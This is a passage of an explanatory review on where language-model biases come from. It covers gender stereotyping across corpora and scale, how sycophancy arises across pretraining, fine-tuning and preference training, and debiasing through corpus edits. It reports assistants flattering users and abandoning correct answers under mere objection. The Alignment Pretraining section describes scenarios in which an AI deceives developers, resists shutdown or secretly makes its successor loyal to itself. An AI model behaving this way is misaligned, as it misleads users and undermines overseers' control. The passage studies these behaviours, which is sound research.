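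The corpora partly explain this. Sentences about almost every group were more negative in the web text than in Wikipedia. Wikipedia used male pronouns significantly more often with "professor" and "teacher", and most of its biographies are about men. But the web text used female pronouns more often with "nurse", which doesn't fit the fall in gender stereotyping among models trained on it. The models were also small and briefly trained, so this 2024 result for BERT doesn't establish a general effect of scale.

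After further training to detect abusive comments, however, larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences that mentioned a group, whichever corpus they had started from. Sentences containing words such as "gay" were exceptions at every size, probably because such words appear so often in the abusive examples. A larger model may therefore store more of a stereotype but rely on it less in a task that has right answers.

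Kabir and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with *n-gram models*, which predict a word by counting what followed the same few words in the corpus. They trained 243 small models on samples of Wikipedia from 2018, 2020 and 2024. Some training sets also included up to 1,000 stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o, at most 0.07% of the text.

The number of layers in a transformer had no consistent effect on its CrowS-Pairs score, but the extra sentences raised the average for ordinary transformers from about 0.42 to 0.48. They barely changed the n-gram models' scores. The age of the text also made a difference, with the same transformers averaging 0.34 on the 2018 sample and 0.47 on the 2020 one. Across the designs, stereotypes about sexual orientation scored highest and those about nationality lowest.

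The benchmark makes these results hard to interpret. Adding stereotypes brought the transformers closer to 0.5, which counts as an improvement on this benchmark. One type of n-gram model scored 0.26 when it used longer runs of words, but a table of word counts is unlikely to have learned to reject three stereotypes out of four. The researchers mention instability as a possible cause. The Wikipedia samples also differed in sentence length as well as age, averaging 22, 29 and 15 words per sentence. The experiment shows that a transformer can respond to a tiny amount of stereotyped text, but it provides little evidence about how Wikipedia's attitudes changed.

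Work on newer models hasn't found a simple relationship between size and bias either. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026), a smaller and a larger Qwen2.5 model with the same training data linked gender to social circumstances in different ways. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) reports that training on human feedback reduced gender bias in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but that gender bias grew in larger models.

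### Current base models lean the other way

Gadhia and colleagues compared stories written by the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 with the American workforce in 2025. The base model gave women a larger share than they really have in nearly all of 84 occupations, contrary to the older finding that base models underrepresent women in most jobs. In a closer study of 15 occupations, the only exceptions were the most male-dominated ones, such as carpentry.

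Post-training shifted the model further in the same direction. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT and 3.14 times the base model's after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. If the base model made 50% of the characters in some occupation women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 76%.

The ranking of the occupations hardly changed. Secretaries and nurses were still the most likely to be women, and mechanics and carpenters the least likely. So a model can overstate the overall share of women while copying the stereotype about which jobs women do. A single average would hide this, as it hid the softened stereotype of homemakers in the first OLMo.

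The SFT examples don't explain the shift, since they contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations refer to men. Gadhia and colleagues did not count genders in the pretraining corpus, so their study can't show whether the base model leans towards women more than the corpus does. The reversal since the first OLMo may come from the new corpus or from the prompts. In the earlier study, the base model continued neutral statements about an occupation, while the later study's prompts asked for a life story and suggested gender as a detail to fill in.

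Stereotyping can also appear in the content of the stories. When the prompt stated the character's gender, post-training made stories about men clearly more varied. Stories about women gained much less variety after SFT, and no significant amount after the later stages. Education had a larger effect than gender on how favourably the stories portrayed their characters. A university degree raised the favourability rating by 0.54 standard deviations, while women were rated 0.20 standard deviations higher than men in the base model.

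### Can text show which patterns a society rejects?

Resnik argues that better measurement or a larger model will not solve the problem. He gives three statements that are statistically true in present-day America: nurses work in healthcare, they mostly wear blue on the job, and they would probably choose a dress for a formal event. The first follows from the meaning of "nurse". The second happens to be true, and nobody minds if someone relies on it. The third also happens to be true, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

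He argues that the training score rewards a model for learning all three patterns because it reflects only how often words occur together. The model also learns indirect links between words that appear near the same other words, so removing the sentences that state a stereotype would not remove the association.

One reply is that people write about stereotypes as well as repeating them. They complain about being mistaken for the nurse, and style guides tell writers not to assume a nurse's gender, but hardly anyone objects to the claim that nurses wear blue. The corpus therefore contains evidence that distinguishes the gender stereotype from the claim about clothing, and a model that predicts complaints well must learn which assumptions provoke them. Resnik concedes that he has no proof that models fail to learn such distinctions.

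This weakens his claim that the text offers no basis for the distinction, but much of his argument still holds. Learning that people object to an assumption gives a model no reason to stop using it for prediction. Suppose nine in ten pronouns referring to nurses are "she". A model that uses this pattern has an average loss of 0.33 on the pronoun, while one that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.69. Next-token prediction therefore rewards a model for learning the objection while keeping the association.

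Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, argue that deciding what counts as a bias, and when it is a problem, takes a moral judgement as well as a description of how people talk. Writers disagree about these judgements, so a corpus contains conflicting ones. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir also see some value in models that copy our stereotypes, because the output can reveal biases in our own concepts. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, for example, continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute".

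Resnik does not accept a model's answers to direct questions as evidence that it has learned the distinction, since an association can persist even when the answers are good. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) supports his caution. It surveyed people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about the gender they associate with 22 jobs and household roles. When asked directly, models gave answers that roughly matched the local ones. When the same models wrote media stories in local languages about someone in one of these roles, the main character was often male, as in films and television made by people.

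A better test of the reply to Resnik would be to train one model on a corpus and another on the same corpus with the objections to stereotypes removed, then compare their stories as well as their answers. If the objections affected only the answers, the model would have learned from them what people disapprove of without changing what it writes by default. Post-training could still use that knowledge by teaching the model to write as the people who object would.

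## Does sycophancy come from the text or from later training?

Post-training teaches a model to write for a user, and this can introduce *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. This bias has no fixed direction, so the assistant may praise a poem for one person and find fault with it for another. A model might also learn the habit from the many conversations in its corpus in which people agree with one another, although no sentence there states the bias the way a writer might state a prejudice about nurses.

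### What raters reward

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people who compare replies during preference training favour the ones that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When the user doubted a correct answer, they often dropped it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even hesitantly, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

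To look for the cause, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's published preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful replies. When the researchers used the reward model from Claude 2's training to select replies, stronger selection increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

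A preference for agreeable replies may not be a preference for flattery, because a reply that agrees with a correct claim is also right. To separate the two, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade both the validity of the user's claim and how far each reply agreed with it. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries.

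These gaps were often largest where the user was right. But on invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Raters sometimes reward unwarranted agreement, but how much depends on who is rating and what researchers ask them to do.

### Early tests of base models

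In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large base models were sycophantic, which suggests that raters are not the only cause. Their prompts began with a short biography of the user. In one, a researcher called Alice disagreed with the claim that most recent work in her field was on the wrong track, then asked whether the assistant agreed with it. Larger models sided with the user much more often. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the pattern appeared even in models with none.

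In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of these tests on OpenAI's models and found almost no sycophancy in the base models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 sided with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, where 50% means no preference. The rate did not grow with model size. The post-trained models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic.

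nostalgebraist also found the Anthropic result puzzling in theory. A base model that matches frequencies needs some reason to expect the assistant in this text to share Alice's opinion, and the prompt gives none. Perez and colleagues had suggested that web text contains many discussions between like-minded people, for example on Reddit. But on other sites people mostly argue, as one reader of the post pointed out, so a base model's answer should depend on which kind of site the prompt resembles. Outsiders could not check which kind of discussion was more common in either company's corpus.

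### Gap, push and flip

Studies of sycophancy usually count how often a model changes its answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that this count mixes how strongly a suggestion moves the model with how far ahead its original answer was. They measured the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each running from a base model to a released assistant.

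Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, and a model gives C a probability of 60% and B a probability of 15%. The *gap* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of C to B, which is 4 to 1, so the gap is 1.39. The researchers then put the sentence "I think the answer is B" in front of the question. If the probabilities change to 40% and 30%, the gap shrinks to 0.29. The *push* is the difference, 1.10, so the sentence cut the odds of C over B by a factor of three. A *flip* occurs if B becomes the most likely answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

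The table applies the same push to three imaginary models.

| Probabilities of C and B before the suggestion | Odds of C against B before | Odds after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 30% | 3 to 2 | 1 to 2 | B |
| 60% and 15% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 3 | C |
| 96% and 1% | 96 to 1 | 32 to 1 | C |

Only the first model flips, although the suggestion moves all three equally. Real models behaved in much the same way. Post-training multiplied the typical gap between a model's top two answers by a factor of 2 to 20, while accuracy on most of the question sets changed by only a few points. When the suggestion came before the question, post-trained models therefore flipped less often than their base models, even though the suggestion moved them at least as much. The larger gap makes a model less likely to change its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

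### The weight of a speaker

Every base model showed *deference*, shifting towards a claim in the prompt, and the size of the shift depended on who made the claim. Yao and colleagues attributed claims to the user, a professor of the subject, a stranger, and a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They ran ten comparisons, such as the professor against the unreliable stranger, for each lineage on four sets of questions. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same suggestion had the larger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. Pretraining had already produced the ranking, just as it produces a preference for newspapers over novels.

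Deferring to a speaker can be a reasonable use of evidence. Suppose a professor answers four-option questions correctly 90% of the time and spreads her mistakes evenly over the other options. If she says B, the odds of B against any other option should rise by a factor of 27 (0.9 divided by 0.1/3). A stranger who is right only 5% of the time, with mistakes spread the same way, does worse than chance, so if he says B, those odds should fall by a factor of about six.

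The models were far from this standard. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the professor's or the user's opinion added only about one unit of log-odds beyond that, multiplying the odds by about 2.7. The unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as the bare mention. No suggestion pushed any of the 13 checkpoints away from the option it named. Much of a base model's deference is therefore a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared in the text, which often predicts the next token well but involves no judgement of the speaker.

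Larger base models weighed the speakers somewhat more sensibly. In Llama 3.1, the user's plain opinion outweighed the professor's by 0.75 units at 8 billion parameters and by 0.13 units at 70 billion. In the Qwen2.5 base models, the user's 0.5-unit advantage became a 0.5-unit advantage for the professor as size increased. Post-training then added a discount for the unreliable stranger's opinion, small in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and about four units in the larger Qwen2.5 assistants. In three of the model families, it also increased the weight of both the professor's and the user's opinions, so the assistants deferred more to users as well as to experts.

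### Giving up an answer

*Capitulation* means giving up a stated answer when the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested it by letting each model answer, then questioning the answer without offering a reason or an alternative. The base models mostly kept their answers, giving up at most 20% of the correct ones at every level of certainty, except that Qwen2.5's base model gave up more on the questions where it was least sure.

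Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned more answers than its base model at every level of certainty. The released models abandoned correct answers more than half the time at the lowest certainty level, and between 6% and 52% of the time at the highest. The increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Tülu 3, which is built on the Llama 3.1 base model, preference training then reduced the abandonment rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose further at each stage.

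Objections that named an alternative answer had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered, post-trained models changed their answers on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. They did so on only 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. In the released OLMo 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 models, being more certain of an answer barely reduced switching. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that weighed the user's claim as evidence would keep its most certain answers more often. Base models were less uniform in this test. The Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half the questions however certain it was, so base and post-trained models differ sharply only when the objection names no alternative.

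The conversation tests cover only three base models, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter. They also measure only the first letter of a multiple-choice answer, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they reply. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, likewise attribute most of the susceptibility to post-training. Their cues included casual hints, wrongly labelled examples and a fake earlier reply from the assistant, and base models generally gave in to them much less. This agrees with the results on capitulation, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for claims placed before a question, where base models changed their answers more often than the models trained from them. The wording of the cues may explain the difference.

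### When yielding appears during training

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant leaves out most of the training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. In one trial, a narrator describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend because the friend has a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, for instance that this was wrong. The user then says they are fairly confident that it was acceptable, and the model gives a second verdict.

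Huang and Cai ran each story with both possible first verdicts, so that a general bias toward the word "wrong" would not be mistaken for yielding to the user. They also ran it with a neutral remark in place of the user's opinion, because some models abandon a verdict without any pressure. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B abandoned the verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. They therefore measured capitulation as the increase in the probability of abandoning the verdict when the user disagreed, compared with the neutral remark.

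In OLMo 3 7B, this measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps during *mid-training*, a late part of pretraining in which the developers add text resembling instructions and answers. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first available checkpoint and showed no trend over the next 52. Apertus 8B stayed low throughout pretraining, although its corpus also contained some instruction-style text, and rose from 0.10 to 0.27 only at supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Such text may therefore encourage yielding, but it is not enough to cause yielding on its own.

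In most lineages, models already capitulated before post-training. Post-training sometimes raised capitulation and sometimes lowered it, by a median of 0.11. Starting from the same OLMo 3 7B base model, the training that produced the ordinary assistant lowered capitulation, while the training that produced the version that reasons before replying raised it. Huang and Cai could locate these changes but not isolate their causes, because the data, objective and length of training all changed together.

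### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can yield to pressure equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern of yielding across 240 stories predicted the released model's. They first removed what the model's answers without pressure already predicted, then scored the checkpoint's prediction of the rest from 0 (no further help) to 1 (a perfect match).

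The base model's median score was 0.03. In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, checkpoints scored between 0.39 and 0.89 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and higher after preference training. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant are both built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. On the peanut story, the user's disagreement raised the probability of abandoning the verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant.

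A tester could use the checkpoint from just before Tülu 3 70B's final training stage to find the fifth of the stories on which the finished model yields most. That checkpoint identified 90% of them, compared with 50% for an assistant trained separately from the same base model and 20% expected by chance. The pattern sometimes forms earlier. For five versions of OLMo 3 7B that skipped SFT and learned only from rewards, the base model's score ranged from 0.33 to 0.94.

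### What supervised fine-tuning adds

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared training stages in three model families with open training data, using three tests. SycEval challenges a model's correct answers to mathematics and medical questions, sometimes with an invented citation, and counts how often the model switches to a wrong one. The opinion test uses biographies like Alice's. ELEPHANT measures social flattery in replies to people seeking advice, for example by checking whether a reply validates their feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts their premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies.

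| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
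| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Every model's score after SFT was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were in OLMo 3. The 92% figure slightly understates the effect of preference training, because 50% on the opinion test means no preference and only the points above 50 count as agreement. By that measure, Tülu 3 after SFT had 83% of the agreement it had after preference training. Training with program-checked rewards, the final stage, also raised OLMo 3's opinion score by 11.7 points.

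The largest changes were in social flattery during SFT. Yang and colleagues used Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. OLMo 3's base model validated the poster's feelings in 5.1% of its replies, and the SFT checkpoint did so in 74.0%. Many of the base model's replies were incoherent, but even among the coherent ones the rate was only 19.6%. Preference training then raised the rate to 87.6%. People who answered the same posts validated the poster 6.7% of the time.

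Yang and colleagues looked for a cause in the data by finding a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and measuring how strongly each dataset produced it. On average, SFT and preference examples scored about the same, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. A high score does not show that a dataset caused the behaviour. Raters could also still be indirectly responsible, because other assistants that had been through preference training wrote many of the SFT examples.

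### How preference training amplifies agreement

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even if it does not create the tendency. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an ideal form of RLHF. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of a reply y to some prompt and r(y) is its reward, the trained probability is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^{βr(y)},

where β sets the strength of the training. A reply with a higher reward gains probability at the expense of the others.

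Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). If every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting reply, then β = 2 multiplies the odds of agreement by e, and the model agrees 40% of the time. At β = 4 it agrees 65% of the time. If correcting replies earned more reward, the same training would reduce agreement. A model that started at 1% agreement would reach only 2.7% at β = 2.

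The difference in reward between an agreeing and a correcting reply depends on how strongly raters prefer one to the other, as well as how often. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. A standard reward model learns from the average log-odds, which here are slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09), so it will favour correction on average even though raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since that person may hold the mistaken belief.

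To test how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers wrote prompts in which the user held a mistaken view and collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from more samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

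This supports the theory and helps explain why preference training had mixed effects in the three families that Yang and colleagues studied. If reward models favour correction on most prompts, preference training should reduce sycophancy in some tests and raise it in others. The experiment started from a model that had already been through SFT, so it shows how preference training changes an existing tendency but not where that tendency came from.

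### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Preference data can also transmit sycophancy without human raters or sycophantic examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 questions it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers, for example by telling it to acknowledge its mistake. The SFT checkpoint gave up 12% of its answers, and the DPO checkpoint gave up 32%.

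In nearly half of OLMo 3's DPO pairs, the preferred reply came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The developers paired the models this way because the larger one usually writes better replies, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer. When Blank and colleagues trained a student model on these pairs alone, it abandoned 35% of its answers. When they swapped the preferred and rejected labels, it abandoned only 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of abandoning answers accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the student's rate.

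The replies looked harmless. Only 4% of the data were multi-turn conversations. A user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and the assistant didn't abandon a right answer in any of them. Contrastive methods such as DPO train a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred replies from the rejected ones, including differences that aren't visible in any single example. SFT on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found very little visible sycophancy in this data, and removing 30,000 suspect pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

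The effect of preference training on sycophancy depends on which models write the replies. Tülu 3's preference data came from a mix of models, and its sycophancy fell slightly during that training. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with ones from the two Qwen3 models, sycophancy more than doubled. The experiment does not explain how Qwen3-32B became sycophantic.

### Why the tests disagree

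Studies reach different conclusions about base models partly because they put different kinds of pressure on different kinds of answer.

| Test | Answer under pressure | What the user provides | Result for base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist, opinion test | None | A biography and an opinion | Side with the user about 54% of the time |
| Yang and colleagues, opinion test | None | A biography and an opinion | Side with the user about 72% of the time |
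| Yao and colleagues, claim before the question | None | An answer, sometimes from an expert | All defer |
| Yao and colleagues, bare objection | The model's own correct answer | No reason and no alternative | Mostly keep the answer |
| Huang and Cai | A verdict written by the researchers | The opposite verdict | Some yield often, others seldom |
| Yang and colleagues, SycEval | The model's own correct answer | A wrong answer, sometimes with false evidence | Switch 59% to 78% of the time |

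Two differences would make base models yield more in Huang and Cai's main test than under the bare objection. The main test challenges a verdict that the researchers wrote, which a model has less reason to keep than an answer it found most probable itself. It also includes an opposing opinion, which gives the model a new answer to copy, while a bare objection does not.

Prompt format matters especially for SycEval. Base models have no chat format, so Yang and colleagues gave them a plain transcript ending with the label "Revised Answer". A document with that label usually gives a changed answer next, so a base model that predicted one would be following the document's form rather than deferring to the user. This may be why base models scored higher than SFT checkpoints in all three families on this test but lower on the other two.

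The opinion tests also differed in method. In one, nostalgebraist read the probabilities of the two lettered options, while Yang and colleagues had a language model judge written replies and discarded the unclear ones. The base models were also from different generations, and the newer ones may have been trained on more text that resembles a conversation with an assistant, which would make them more likely to predict that the assistant agrees with the user.

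The results for OLMo 3 7B seem to conflict as well. Its capitulation rate rose by 20 points at the preference stage in Blank and colleagues' test but by only 3.3 points in SycEval. SycEval's prompts argue for a specific wrong answer, and the SFT checkpoint already gave way to such arguments 60.5% of the time. Its rate under the milder challenges in Blank and colleagues' test was 12%, which left more room for an increase. A single sycophancy score would hide that one stage of training can barely change how a model responds to arguments while making it much more likely to give in to a plain objection.

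### Text, testimony or curated examples

How much of a model's sycophancy is copied from human writing depends on the behaviour. ELEPHANT used the same language model to score flattery in replies that people and models wrote to the same requests. On general advice questions, people validated the user's feelings in 19.3% of replies. The three base models did so in 22% to 30% of all their replies, which is close to the human rate, but in 37% to 47% of their coherent replies. After SFT the rates rose sharply, to between 65% and 84%. By contrast, people accepted the user's premise in 63.3% of replies and base models in 80% to 86%, so most of that tendency was present before post-training.

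Deference to a claim in the prompt also comes from pretraining, and part of it is a reasonable use of testimony. People usually write things they believe, so a model that ignored their claims would predict text badly. But a reasonable reader would treat a claim from someone who is almost always wrong as evidence against it, and no base model did. Assistants also respond to information that is not testimony. In 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points, although the profile gave no evidence for the user's claim. Mentioning a party likewise gives no evidence for a political claim, yet some assistants change their political answers when a user does so.

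The evidence that sycophancy comes from curated examples is strongest for emotional flattery and for giving in to an objection that offers no argument. Both increased sharply during supervised fine-tuning in most of the model families tested. Developers chose the examples used at that stage, so the behaviour is not simply a bias of the people who wrote the web. Human raters may also have contributed, since their preferences may have shaped the assistants that wrote the examples. But later training can increase sycophancy without human raters. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an automated judge, its rate of inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher if the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than if they played those values down.

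## Can a bias be removed by changing the text or the later training?

If the examples that developers choose can make a model more sycophantic, other choices might remove a bias. Trying to remove a bias also helps locate it. If deleting certain sentences from a corpus reduces the bias, those sentences were probably one of its causes. If later training suppresses it for some prompts but not others, the model probably still has it.

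We can say that later training *removes* a disposition if the model then behaves like one that never had it, whatever the prompt. It *covers* the disposition if the model behaves well in situations like those in the training examples but the old behaviour returns in other situations.

### Editing the text before training

The clearest test is to train a new model on an edited corpus, but this takes a lot of computing. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, looked for a substitute that takes less. Their small models learn to fill in hidden words, as BERT does, from about 100 million words of text that include children's books and subtitles. One training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

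To check whether the small model could stand in for BERT, the researchers applied the same debiasing methods to both and compared the changes in bias and language skill. The correlation was 0.981. This probably overstates the match, because the researchers compared only a handful of methods and calculated the correlation using the weighting of bias and skill that makes it highest.

They then edited the small models' corpus in several ways, and made control edits that changed it by the same amount without targeting bias. They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and a similar test.

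| Change to the corpus | Bias | Language skill |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word | Clearly lower | Slower to develop, nearly normal by the end |
| Control: add as many random duplicates | Slightly lower | Same loss |
| Delete toxic and hateful sentences (3.39% of the corpus) | Much lower | Slightly worse |
| Control: delete as many harmless sentences | Fell by less | Same loss |
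| Have Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly better |
| Have a model randomly change the gender or race of people mentioned | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly better |

The controls show that the content of the edits mattered, not just the change in the corpus's size. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that rewriting may have had less effect than deletion because Llama brought its own biases into the text. Llama was also told to keep each sentence's meaning, so a prejudice could survive in politer words.

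These models do not predict the next token, and the tests cover only simple English sentences. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using the method to find promising edits, which researchers would then have to test on larger models.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Deleting unwanted text may not be best if developers plan to correct the model later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained OLMo models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text. To this they added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus.

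They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was *steering*, which, as a model writes, shifts its internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text. The table gives an automated toxicity rating, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts.

| Treatment | Filtered text only | With 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
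| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic but made every treatment work better. With steering, the benefit was greatest when 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it shrank at higher shares. Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to a clearer internal representation of toxicity. After training with 25% 4chan posts, probes of the model's internal activity recognised toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately on average. But the probes became very accurate in more parts of the network, and steering acts on those parts.

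Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised it only to 2.65.

By the definitions above, steering covers toxicity rather than removing it, because the model is as toxic as before when the steering is off. Anyone who can download the model can turn the steering off. Steering may also work less well on the shared stereotypes in ordinary prose, which lack a distinctive vocabulary like that of 4chan's abuse.

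### Text about AI systems

A corpus also contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or attack people. A model that answers as an AI assistant might therefore predict that an assistant behaves that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens.

They trained four versions. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one version, these documents showed AI systems choosing *misaligned* actions, such as deceiving their developers or resisting shutdown, and for the other, the actions their developers intended.

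Each test question put the model in the role of an AI choosing between two actions. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and could secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents described the same situations as 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

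| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions | Matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding 1% favourable text had a much larger effect than filtering, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining text. Doing both was only slightly better than adding the favourable text alone, and most of that difference disappeared after post-training. As with implanted facts, direct statements had the most effect. Classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion were much less effective than articles describing what an AI did in a dangerous situation.

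The models in the last column had all been through the same SFT and DPO and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which fits the 4chan result. But this held only when the documents were spread throughout pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added them only near the end, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time.

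The favourable documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps. The model trained on ordinary text was not far from the 50% that guessing between two options would give. A model's answer to a written question is also weak evidence of what it would do if it could act.

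### Does bias carry over into a fine-tuned model?

Many organisations fine-tune a pretrained model for one narrow job. According to the *bias transfer hypothesis*, the stereotypes the model learned in pretraining reappear in that job. Steed, Panda and colleagues tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) with RoBERTa, an older model like BERT. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia.

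Before fine-tuning, the researchers altered the model by adding random noise to some of its parameters, by subtracting a pattern associated with gender, or by skipping pretraining. These changes greatly affected the stereotypes in the starting model but barely affected those in the fine-tuned one. However much of the gender pattern they subtracted, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even without pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations was nearly the same as with it (a correlation of 0.93).

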